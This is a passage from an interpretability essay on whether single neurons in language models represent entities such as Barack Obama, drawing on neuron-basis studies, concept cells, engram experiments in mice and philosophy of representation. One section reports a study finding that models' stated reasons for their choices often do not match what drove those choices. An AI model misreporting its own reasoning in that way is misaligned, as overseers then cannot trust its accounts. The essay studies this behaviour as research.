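$$\text{red} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{green} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{blue} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If red and green are both present, the neurons hold the sum, (0.5, 0.87). The dot product of this state with each direction is about 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. Ignoring negative values correctly gives red and green. But if all three colours are present, the sum is (0, 0) and no colour can be read from it, so the scheme works only if few concepts are active at once. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret. The first neuron is at 1 for red and at −0.5 for green or blue, so it responds to all three.

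A language model knows about many things and any one passage mentions few of them, so superposition seemed likely. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to recover the separate directions. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the features these autoencoders learn with neurons, using facts in Gemma 2 2B. Removing the features associated with a fact reduced the probability of the right answer by 85 percent, while setting the associated neurons to zero reduced it by 45 percent. They also had another language model predict when each feature or neuron would be active. The correlation between its predictions and the actual activations averaged 0.63 for features and 0.18 for neurons.

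These figures somewhat overstate the features' advantage over neurons. The best features came from the residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier layer, so removing one can remove the effects of many neurons. Features learned from the MLP activations themselves are a fairer comparison, and they scored 73 percent and 0.58, still well above the neurons' scores. Removing a feature also means replacing the model's state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of it, which may cause some of the damage.

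In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Many had looked at the MLP's output, which adds together the contributions of all neurons, instead of the activations of the neurons themselves. Switching to activations reduced the number of units needed to explain a behaviour about a hundredfold. With a better way of scoring each neuron's contribution, about 200 neurons accounted almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and learned features did no better.

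They then gave the instruction-tuned version of this model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron in layer 23 seemed to make the model name a capital. By changing only this neuron's activation, between zero and twice its normal value, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples, say from "Austin" to "Texas". Like an entity cell, this neuron causally affects the model's answers, but it controls one relation across many entities rather than many relations of one entity.

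The Dallas question also suggests how a model can answer questions about an entity without an entity cell. The model is the same version of Llama in which Yona and colleagues could restore answers for only 5 entities. Arora and colleagues list two neurons that help it recognise Dallas. According to automatic descriptions, one responds primarily to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. If the descriptions are right, neither neuron is specific to Dallas, although both are easy to understand. Together with other neurons, they lead the model to identify Texas and then Austin.

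Work from late 2026 makes a stronger case for neurons. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" during training, then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

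The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata stresses that it depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one counts. For example, one neuron in the essay responds to Donald Trump, but at weaker activations it also responds to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Whether to call it a neuron for Trump or for Trump-related things depends on whether one counts those weaker activations. The entity-cell search would not distinguish between the two.

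In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model and used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a given passage. The predictions were right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison because random text rarely contains anything close to what the neuron responds to. They accept that some neurons mix concepts, and they describe a Colorado neuron that also responds, though rarely, to "Tornado". The two words end in the same letters, so this may be another case where spelling and meaning are mixed up.

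Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write instead of what activates them. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still respond to cats on one occasion and cars on another, as long as it contributed one concept at a time. Their main example is a neuron in Llama that adds the word "John" both when the answer is the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's output is clear, but two unrelated entities share the name, so showing that a neuron has one job is not enough to show that it stands for one entity.

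Clear neurons can also be very numerous. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token for its predictions to get only slightly worse. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 14,000, and the largest about 286,000. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons are generally related to the fact. So even if 90 percent of neurons turn out to have one job, it would still be unusual for one neuron to control a fact. The debate makes an Obama neuron more plausible but gives little reason to expect one for every entity a model has learned about.

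### Concept cells in the human brain

Yona and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with the grandmother-cell hypothesis. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the idea began as a joke. Its best-known support comes from people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted in their brains for medical reasons. Quiroga and colleagues used the electrodes to record single cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, while the patients looked at pictures. One cell responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to Halle Berry, including a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now often call such cells concept cells.

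These brain cells do resemble entity cells. Both kinds respond to one person or place in several forms, which can differ so much that no simple feature of the input explains the response. But Quiroga and colleagues titled a 2008 article "Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe". By sparse they mean that each concept activates only a small share of the cells. A grandmother cell would have to respond to one concept and nothing else, but the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

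There is also a statistical reason to doubt that such cells respond to only one thing. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 people, places and objects, and experimenters show pictures of 100 of them while recording 40 cells. If each cell responded to exactly one of the 20,000, the experimenters would expect 40 × 100/20,000 = 0.2 responsive cells per session, or one in every five sessions. In practice, experimenters found such cells regularly. The most likely explanation is that each cell responds to many things, most of which the patient never saw during the experiment.

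Similar arithmetic shows that the list of entity cells is only weak evidence that each neuron belongs to one entity. Apart from the three pairs of names with the same last word, no two of the 200 entities share a top neuron. But 200 entities form only 19,900 pairs. If the model assigned entities at random to just 10,000 neurons, we would expect about two accidental matches, with a 14 percent chance of seeing none. If it assigned 100,000 entities this way, each of those neurons would be the top neuron for about ten of them. Assignment is probably not random, so this is only a rough guide.

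Researchers can find out what a neuron responds to much more directly in a language model than in a brain. They can run the model on millions of passages and list everything that activates neuron 10,941, but Yona and colleagues report no such list.

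## What a model's ordinary answers show

The simplest way to find out whether Qwen2.5-7B can name Obama's wife is to ask it. Yona and colleagues did this first, and their main injection results cover only questions the model had answered correctly. Those answers had already shown that the model has the answer "Michelle", so restoring it with the neuron shows something about how the model can reach it.

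A neuron that restores answers would be better evidence of knowledge if the model couldn't answer correctly when asked. Suppose the model gets a fact about Obama wrong whenever the prompt names him, but gets it right when an experimenter strengthens the neuron associated with him. If nobody used the correct answer to choose the neuron or how much to strengthen it, the answer almost certainly came from the weights, and the earlier mistakes were failures to retrieve it. Yona and colleagues don't report such results for individual questions, but other researchers have found many facts that models seem to have stored and don't give when asked.

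### Answers that a model can rank but not give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowing a fact as ranking answers correctly. One lists right answers and plausible wrong ones, uses information from the model to give each a score, and compares them in pairs:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

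Under that scoring method, the model knows the fact perfectly if *K* is 1. The full definition averages *K* over every wording of the question, but the experiments used one wording per question to save computing time.

The score can be external, such as the probability the model gives to an answer, or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also be internal, computed by a probe from the model's state after the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than any external one.

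In one example, the researchers asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three of them. When the model was asked whether each answer was true, its responses ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

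The study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers. The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent in Gemma and 14 percent in Llama. For 56 percent of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right. When the researchers added the right answer to these lists, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9 percent of all questions in the study.

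The probe is unlikely to have learned only to recognise likely answers. Its training examples of correct answers were mostly the model's own first choices, so such a probe would have ranked an answer the model never produced near the bottom. Luck is also an unlikely explanation. The probe ranked the right answer first for about a sixth of the questions that the model always got wrong. A random ranking would do this about 5 percent of the time if there were 20 different wrong answers, and 1,000 attempts at a hard question should produce many more than 20. The probe could still have used general clues, for example that a Norwegian novelist's husband probably has a Norwegian name, which would be partial knowledge at best.

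A bigger problem is that the model may not use the information the probe reads. The model never produces the answer, so its behaviour gives no sign that it uses this information. It would be more convincing if switching on a neuron made the model produce the missing answer, because the model would then be using what it had stored.

### Facts that come out with reasoning

Like a neuron, intermediate text might bring out such an answer. Many recent models can write this text, usually called reasoning or thinking, before they answer, and it helps with recall as well as mathematics.

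Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, given the passage leading up to it, could complete the sentence or answer a question placed there. They counted it as known if the model could answer four questions without the passage, two in the usual direction and two reversed. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

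Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as storing a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. If it had a 90 percent chance of passing each test independently, it would store 99 percent of the facts and know only 66 percent, even if every question were equally hard. Results on the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it still makes the headline figures hard to interpret.

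The effect of reasoning is better evidence, because the test is the same with and without it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most about 20 percent of the facts they had not stored. If reasoning mainly helped models guess, one would expect a smaller difference.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps. They used models whose reasoning can be turned on or off, so the weights were the same either way, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. They also call their measure pass@k, but here *k* counts complete answers, not likely next tokens. Reasoning raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in every model, and nearly doubled it in one case. Most of the questions needed only one fact, and questions with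 several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones.

Some of the benefit came from the extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on an easier set. Writing the phrase once helped less, and very long filler made the results worse.

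The content of the reasoning also mattered. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning turned off. These facts recovered most of the gain from reasoning over many attempts, while meaningless text of similar length recovered much less. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly, but it could after listing the first nine.

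This kind of recall can fail because the model may invent the intermediate facts. On the easier set, 71.1 percent of answers were correct when every fact the researchers could check was true, but only 32.2 percent were correct when at least one was false. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. A much smaller difference remained. They measured it by the slope of a fitted line, and random variation between small samples would push that slope in the same direction.

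Reasoning therefore makes it harder to show that a model can reach a fact only through its neuron. An experimenter should first ask for the fact with reasoning turned on, preferably many times. Even that may not be enough, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models don't reason in the way best for recall unless prompted or trained to. The work on related facts also suggests another way injection could work. Switching on the Obama neuron might help the model much as a list of facts about him would, by making everything associated with him easier to recall.

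### Recovering a memory in amnesic mice

Neuroscientists have already done the missing experiment in animals. *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia* (Ryan, Roy and colleagues, 2015) reported that direct stimulation brought back a fear memory that mice had lost and that ordinary cues could not restore. An engram is the lasting change that learning leaves in the brain, and engram cells are the cells that carry it. *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2017) extended this work.

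1. Modify cells in the hippocampus so that those active during training make a light-sensitive protein. A drug in the food prevents this tagging until a day before training.
2. Give the mice foot shocks in a chamber.
3. Immediately afterwards, inject half of them with anisomycin, which stops cells from making new proteins and so disrupts lasting memory. Inject the others with saline.
4. A day later, return the mice to the chamber. The saline mice freeze in fear, and the anisomycin mice freeze much less.
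5. The next day, put them in a different chamber and shine blue light on the tagged cells. Both groups freeze while the light is on, and neither does while it is off.

When the mice returned to the first chamber the next day, without the light, the anisomycin group was amnesic again. Light also brought back the fear in other groups 5 and 8 days after training.

The light carries no information about shocks, so the researchers infer that the memory survived. The light only activates cells that were active during training, so whatever turns that activity into fear must already be in the brain. Roy and colleagues argue that the pattern of connections between engram cells does this. When they blocked the tagged cells' connections to the next region, light no longer caused freezing. Blocking the connections into the tagged cells did not change the light's effect.

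In that experiment, saline mice with blocked outgoing connections did not freeze in response to light, but they froze normally when they returned to the chamber. The researchers think natural recall probably used another pathway. So stimulation can fail to trigger a memory that the animal can still recall naturally. Similarly, Qwen2.5-7B often answers correctly about entities whose neurons don't restore answers when activated.

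The inference needs several controls. Light might frighten the mice, so Roy and colleagues checked that it caused no freezing before training. Activating any group of hippocampal cells might also cause freezing. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, a study of memories that mice form in infancy and later forget, tested this by tagging a similar number of cells in animals that received no shock, and light did not make those animals freeze. Stimulation can also create a memory instead of recovering one. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014), in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, describe how activating tagged cells while presenting something new can link the two and produce a false memory.

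The effect also depends on the strength of the stimulation. At the weakest of three laser settings, light caused freezing only in the saline mice, and the anisomycin mice needed about twice the power. Roy and colleagues report results for all three settings, but the entity-cell study reports only the best of nine strengths.

The finding is still in dispute. *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* notes that published results conflict, and reports that blocking protein production for six hours abolished artificial recall, in which researchers activate the engram cells directly with light or a drug. A single dose of anisomycin may leave part of the memory intact. *Commentary: Rehebbilitating Memory*, a response to a later article by two of the researchers behind the 2015 study, agrees that the memory survives but disagrees about why the mice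 can't recall it. Giving amnesic animals the drug that caused their amnesia again before the test can restore recall, which suggests that they remember best in the bodily state in which they learned.

The comparison with the Obama neuron fails mainly because the mice could not recall the shock when they returned to the chamber, whereas the model could answer the scored questions when the prompt named Obama. Replacing his name with X removes the cue but leaves the model's memory intact, rather like never returning a healthy mouse to the chamber. Another difference is that the mouse researchers tagged cells during the learning they wanted to study, while Yona and colleagues chose neurons by their response to a name long after training.

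The model's answer is in one respect better evidence than a mouse's freezing, because a mouse freezes in much the same way whatever it fears, while "Michelle" is one of thousands of possible answers. A closer parallel would start with a model trained to stop answering questions about Obama. If switching on his neuron at a normal strength brought back the right answers, and switching on another entity's neuron did not, then the training probably blocked access to the facts without erasing them.

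### The same fact backwards and in other words

A single right answer, however one obtains it, is little evidence of how much a model knows. One way to learn more is to ask the question in reverse. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues documented the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" often fail when a question starts from B. For instance, a model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played their first show (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which famous band played its first show there.

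Language models still have more trouble recalling facts in reverse, though less than they used to. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without reasoning, recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when asked in the usual direction and 74 percent when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models showed this kind of gap. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 percentage points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the models they were easier.

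The multiple-choice result doesn't quite support Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that the models have the association in both directions and merely fail to recall it in one. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can recall where Oasis first played and match this to the question, using only the association it learned in the usual direction. The improvement with reasoning has a similar explanation, since a model can list candidate bands and check each one.

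Rewording seems to matter less. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stay close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones, and none of 104 statistical tests showed a significant difference. But these tests compare overall performance, so they can't show whether a model still answers a particular question correctly when it is reworded. If each wording works for 80 percent of facts, the share for which both work could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent.

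One would also expect someone who knows a fact to know some of its consequences. Gekhman and colleagues mention that knowing Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that Paris is in France, but they leave such related facts out of their definition of knowledge. When a model misses such a consequence, the failure is hard to interpret, because the model may have every fact it needs and still be unable to combine them.

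Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, construct a simplified model in which the vector for a person contains the vectors for all of that person's attributes, and a small MLP selects the one that the question asks about. Small models that they trained learned solutions of this kind. This makes it more plausible that the vector an entity cell writes could contain facts, although the evidence from full-size language models is only preliminary. To answer a question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of X?", the model has to look up one person and then another. They prove that such a model needs either much larger vectors or a much larger network to do this without writing anything down, but not if it writes out the intermediate steps. A model that fails to answer the question in one step may therefore know both who X's wife is and who her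 mother is.

### Inferring a belief from many answers

The evidence so far concerns one fact at a time. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether a model's many different responses are consistent enough to attribute a single belief to it. They gave models cases such as a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, using 16 prompts for each case. In some prompts they asked how likely the disease was, and in others they asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at given odds.

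They then tried to explain all 16 responses to a case with one number *z* between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, the assumed relationship is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Here *α* and *β* describe how the model responds to that prompt in general, and only *z* changes from patient to patient. The researchers estimated *z* from one group of responses and used it to predict the others, which works only if the responses have something in common.

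The predictions worked well for the most capable models and much less well for weaker ones. Across kidney disease, a game of hidden identities and forecasts of social-science experiments, the predictions for capable models ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve them. The predictions also worked for new subjects and for kinds of instruction that the researchers had not used to fit the relationship.

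This is good evidence that the responses depend on a common internal estimate, but not that the estimate is right, since a model that consistently overrated every patient's risk could do equally well. The prompts also include the relevant details of each case, so the study provides little evidence about stored facts.

A model's account of its own decisions is a less reliable guide. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as drugs with low, medium or high ratings for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. They fitted a simple formula to each model's choices to show how much weight each attribute carried. The formula correctly predicted 80.4 percent of new choices, but the attribute that models named as most important matched the formula's only 61 percent of the time.

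The second figure makes the models look worse than they are. Freedman and Toni define the most important attribute as the one that best supports the choice the formula *predicts*. When the prediction is wrong, a model that gives a sensible reason for its real choice will name an attribute that favours the other option, so its reason can't match the formula's. If this happens in all the wrongly predicted cases, the agreement in the correctly predicted cases is 61/80.4, or about 76 percent. The models still give a different reason in about a quarter of those cases, although the formula might be wrong about what drove the choice.

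These studies suggest testing the Obama neuron by looking at a set of answers together. If switching it on determines who the model takes X to be, that identity should predict the model's answers to many different questions. Asking the model who it takes X to be would be a less reliable test.

### Ten questions for one neuron

The following facts would test how broadly the Obama neuron applies. Several come from prompts that Yona and colleagues used when they tried to change a model's answer for the name of Obama's wife.

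| | Question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is the spouse of X? | Michelle | The original fact |
| 2 | To whom is X married? | Michelle | Rewording |
| 3 | In which US state was X born? | Hawaii | A second fact |
| 4 | Who was X's vice president? | Joe Biden | A third fact |
| 5 | What is the title of X's first memoir? | *Dreams from My Father* | A longer answer |
| 6 | Which political party does X belong to? | Democratic | A fact shared with many politicians |
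| 7 | Which ocean surrounds the state where X was born? | Pacific | A consequence |
| 8 | Malia and Sasha are the daughters of whom: X or George W. Bush? | X | The reverse direction |
| 9 | Was X vice president before becoming president? | No | Telling Obama from Biden |
| 10 | X is visiting Paris. Which country is Paris the capital of? | France | An unrelated fact |

The experimenter should first ask all ten questions with Obama's name to see which ones the model can answer. They should then inject at a single strength, chosen on other entities, and score whole answers instead of first tokens. Questions 8 and 9 each need a comparison with a different correct answer, because a model might always choose X or always say no. For question 8, the experimenter should also ask about Barbara and Jenna, Bush's daughters. For question 9, they could look for a Biden neuron and check that it changes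 the answer to yes. Donald Trump's neuron should bring back answers about Trump instead.

If the neuron restored only the first two answers, it would give access to only one fact, and calling it an entity cell would be misleading. If "Michelle" also became more likely on questions 3 and 10, the neuron would probably be working by lexical priming. If the model got the party right but named the wrong vice president, or said that X had been vice president, the neuron would have given it a signal about Democrats or recent presidents in general.

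If the neuron instead restored the answers to questions 1 to 6 but not 7 to 9, the most important comparison would be with the prompts that name Obama. If the model also failed those three questions when given his name, the limit would be in the model, not the neuron. If it answered them correctly with the name, the neuron would give access to a range of facts about Obama but would not do everything his name does. Success on all ten questions, along with correct answers to the partner questions, would be strong evidence that the neuron can determine who the question is about. The model would still have shown no more knowledge of Obama than it does when the prompt names him.

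Only a question that the model gets wrong when given the name and right when the neuron is activated could add to that knowledge. One such answer might be luck, so the experimenter would have to repeat the question with the name, using several wordings, many samples and, if the model has it, reasoning turned on. If the model still failed with the name but kept answering correctly with the neuron activated at an ordinary strength, it would be in much the same position as the amnesic mice.

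## When a unit counts as representing an entity

If switching on the Obama neuron at an ordinary strength restored the answers to all ten questions, the neuron would control who the model's answers are about. It might still not represent Obama, because a part can control an outcome without carrying information about anything. For example, an ignition key controls whether a car's engine runs without representing the engine.

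In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned the requirements that philosophers commonly place on representations into tests for language models. A set of internal states represents a property of the input if the states carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and a state can misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as common ground among rival theories, not as a complete definition. The paper's examples are mostly grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Here the property is whether the text concerns Barack Obama.

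### Information about Obama

States carry information about a property, on Harding's account, if a probe can predict the property from them on inputs outside its training set. The probe's average loss *L* sets a lower limit on the amount:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h) \ge H(Z) - L$$

*H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property *Z* before seeing the state *h*, and *H*(*Z*|*h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of the test prompts concern Obama, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the states carry at least 0.8 bits. The initial uncertainty depends on the mix of prompts. If all 200 entities in the study appeared equally often, it would be only 0.045 bits for Obama, and a probe could achieve that loss without using the neuron, by always giving Obama a probability of 1 in 200.

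Harding adds that a single state carries no information by itself. An activation of 4 is evidence of Obama only because the neuron stays low on most other texts. So if the neuron represents Obama, that depends on its pattern of activity over many texts.

A probe that read only the Obama neuron could presumably distinguish his name from generic text, since the search selected the neuron for that contrast. Yona and colleagues don't report whether such a probe could also distinguish him from his namesakes, so the neuron may carry information about a property other than the one they have in mind.

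### Use, and what reversing the neuron does

To test for use, Harding proposes an intervention that makes a state less informative about the property without changing its other information. If the model uses the information about the property, its output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99 percent of the time and "are" 1 percent. If blurring the difference between singular and plural led to an even split, that would be good evidence of use. A change to 99 percent "was" and 1 percent "were" would not, because the verb would still be singular 99 percent of the time.

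Similarly, a model that can no longer identify the person a question is about should still answer "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" with somebody's name. If it stopped producing names, the intervention probably damaged something else. The suppression score that Yona and colleagues report depends only on the probability of the right answer, so it can't distinguish a wrong name from an answer that isn't a name.

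Their suppression experiment also does something different to the information. Suppose that a probe converts the neuron's activation *a* into a probability that the text concerns Obama:

$$P(\text{Obama}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(a-2)}}$$

| Setting | Activation | Probe's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's name, no intervention | 4 | 0.98 |
| Halfway | 2 | 0.50 |
| Average over entities | 0.1 | 0.02 |
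| Multiplied by −3 | −12 | Less than one in a trillion |

Only the halfway setting makes this probe's output uncertain. Multiplying by −3 produces the opposite output, with higher confidence than before. In Harding's terms, Yona and colleagues have *modified* the information rather than ablated it. A modification can still support an explanation if the output changes as the explanation predicts. Here, we would expect the model to lose the facts about Obama if it received a strong signal that the text was about someone else.

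Injection modifies the unit in the other direction, and it is better evidence that the model uses the unit. Many kinds of damage could make a correct answer about Obama less likely, whereas few changes would make that answer more likely when the prompt names nobody.

Harding also requires that probes for unrelated properties give nearly the same predictions before and after an intervention. For example, a researcher could check whether the state still looks like the state for a person's name, or for an American. Nobody can check every property, so Harding suggests comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size. Yona and colleagues report neither check for suppression. For injection, the wrong-neuron control partly serves as such a check.

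### Mistakes that a misfiring would explain

A representation should help to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the internal state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, without changing other properties, and checks whether BERT now accepts the sentence. If it does, the original state misrepresented the word.

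The error the experimenters plant in the X prompt shows what a misfiring would do. It doesn't show that misfirings happen on ordinary text or cause any of the model's mistakes, and Yona and colleagues report no test of either.

Such a test could start with the neuron that the search selected for both Troy and Helen of Troy. In Greek myth, Helen came from Sparta. If a model outputs Troy as her birthplace, it might be retrieving facts about the city because the Troy neuron is active at the end of her name.

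1. Collect questions that the model gets wrong when the prompt names the entity. The study already has 153.
2. Record whether another entity's cell is active at the name, and whether the wrong answer would be right for that other entity.
3. Lower that cell's activation to its average, leave everything else alone, and ask again.
4. Make an equally large change to an unrelated neuron, and try step 3 on mistakes for which no other entity's cell was active.

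If lowering the Troy neuron's activation changed the answer from "Troy" to "Sparta" and the control changes did not, the misfiring would explain the mistake. If entity cells behaved normally on nearly all wrong answers, those mistakes would have to arise elsewhere. The neurons could still represent entities, since a reliable signal is seldom wrong, but their only known errors would be the ones experimenters had caused.

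The Troy neuron may not be misfiring here, because the text does refer to Troy. Its activity is correct if later layers use it to detect any mention of the city, but an error if they use it to determine whose birthplace to look up. Philosophers also disagree about cases in which a mechanism works as usual on an unusual input. Harding notes that some theories don't count these as misrepresentation, and a text about the Japanese city of Obama might be such a case.

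### Triggers, addresses and records

Injection shows that an activation is sufficient for an answer, given the rest of the model. A *trigger*, an *address* or a *record* could each pass that test. A trigger only sets off a process, as a doorbell button does. An address leads to information stored elsewhere, as a library shelf mark leads a reader to a biography of Obama without telling them whom he married. A record, or content-bearing state, contains the information itself, like an index card that lists Obama's wife, birthplace and party.

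Asking several questions about an entity can distinguish a trigger from an address or a record. A trigger for "Michelle" would produce "Michelle" whatever the question, while an address or a record would also help with a question about Obama's birthplace. Most of the 79 entities had only one known-answer question, so the published results can't rule out a trigger for them.

Separating an address from a record is harder. One could let the neuron write its vector, then stop later MLPs from adding anything while attention still copies what is already there. The model might still answer "Michelle" if the vector were a record, but not if it were an address. This test may be too strict, since later layers could need their MLPs to read even a complete record.

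A less demanding test, which needs only the model's weights, would compare the vectors that the neurons write. One could train a probe to predict a city's country from the vector its entity cell writes, then test the probe on cities outside the training set. Success would show that the vectors carry some facts, though not that the model uses them.

The two may also overlap. In the Dewey system that many libraries use, 973.932 is the number for United States history during Obama's presidency, so a librarian who knows the system can tell a book's subject from the number without finding the book. An entity cell's vector could likewise carry a few broad facts, such as "American" and "politician", while later layers supply the rest.

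### Why the wiring is the way it is

In the 1980s, the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. The *triggering cause* of a doorbell's ringing is the press of the button. The *structuring cause* is the reason that pressing the button rings a bell instead of turning on a light, such as an electrician's decision to wire it that way. Dretske argued that a state's meaning helps to explain behaviour as a structuring cause. In his view, an internal state represents something if it came to control behaviour because it indicated that thing.

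This is why a definition of representation in terms of function, such as Williams and colleagues', requires more than a causal effect. The experimenters control a triggering cause when they set the Obama neuron's activation. The structuring cause is the training that adjusted the weights until later layers responded to the neuron's vector as they now do. If training made those adjustments because the neuron was active on text about Obama, the neuron meets Dretske's condition.

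That is the most natural explanation for a neuron that both responds to a name and affects answers about its bearer, but the evidence for it is indirect. Better evidence could come from OLMo, whose developers publish versions of the model saved during training. A researcher could follow one of its working entity cells through these versions. On Dretske's account, the cell's effect on answers should grow after it begins to respond to the name. If the effect came first, the response to the name could not explain why later layers came to depend on the cell.

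### A switch or a dial

Causes also differ in what the philosopher James Woodward calls *causal specificity*. A radio's power switch determines whether there is any sound, and its tuning dial determines which station plays. Both affect what comes out of the speaker, but the dial is a more specific cause because its many settings correspond to many different outcomes.

The Obama neuron by itself resembles the switch. As far as the published results show, raising the strength from 1 to 200 either restores facts about Obama or fails to, and doesn't move the model's answers from one president to the next. The full set of entity cells is more like a row of buttons, each preset to a different station. With 41 entities that pass the injection test, choosing a button could provide up to log₂ 41 ≈ 5.4 bits of information about who the answers concern, compared with 1 bit for a switch.

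The comparison to radio buttons assumes that each neuron brings up its own entity when the question stays the same, which Yona and colleagues don't report testing. If each one does, the neurons together are a better candidate for a code for entities than any single neuron. This would also fit their description of the neurons as a vocabulary, since a word is useful partly because a speaker could have chosen another.

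A unit can also be specific to an entity without representing it. Each piano key controls its own note, but a pianist's mistake in pressing the wrong key doesn't make that key a false representation of anything.

### Whether an address represents what it leads to

Yona and colleagues favour the address reading, in which the neuron selects facts about Obama without containing them. If that reading is right, one can reasonably ask whether the neuron can represent him.

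Names suggest that a unit can represent an entity without encoding facts about it. The name "Barack Obama" doesn't reveal whom he married, but it refers to him, and someone who writes it on the wrong form has made a mistake about a person. Harding's criteria also require information about only one property, which can be the entity that a text concerns. A bare label can carry that information.

One could reply that an address is about a place, not about whatever is there. If someone swaps two books, the shelf mark still leads to the same spot and hasn't become false. The neuron's vector might similarly select a region of the model's weights and be no more connected to the man than a shelf is. A name is different because people use it to talk about its bearer and correct each other when they get it wrong. Harding's framework doesn't settle this dispute, because it fixes the task in advance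 to avoid the question of how a model's states come to refer to the world.

Unlike a shelf mark, the neuron becomes active when somebody mentions Obama. It is more like a slip on which a library clerk writes the shelf mark after hearing a reader's request. The slip contains no facts about Obama, but it can be wrong about what the reader asked for, and the reader then gets the wrong book. An entity cell that behaved like this would represent whom the text concerns, which is a minimal kind of content.

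### When any network fits any account

The address reading treats recall as a two-step procedure, in which the model identifies the entity and then looks up the requested fact. *Causal abstraction* is a formal way of checking whether a network follows such a procedure. A researcher chooses a map that specifies which part of the network's state counts as "the entity", then copies that part from a run on Trump into a run on Obama. If the network follows the procedure, its answer to a question about Obama's spouse should change to "Melania". The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer measures how well the procedure fits.

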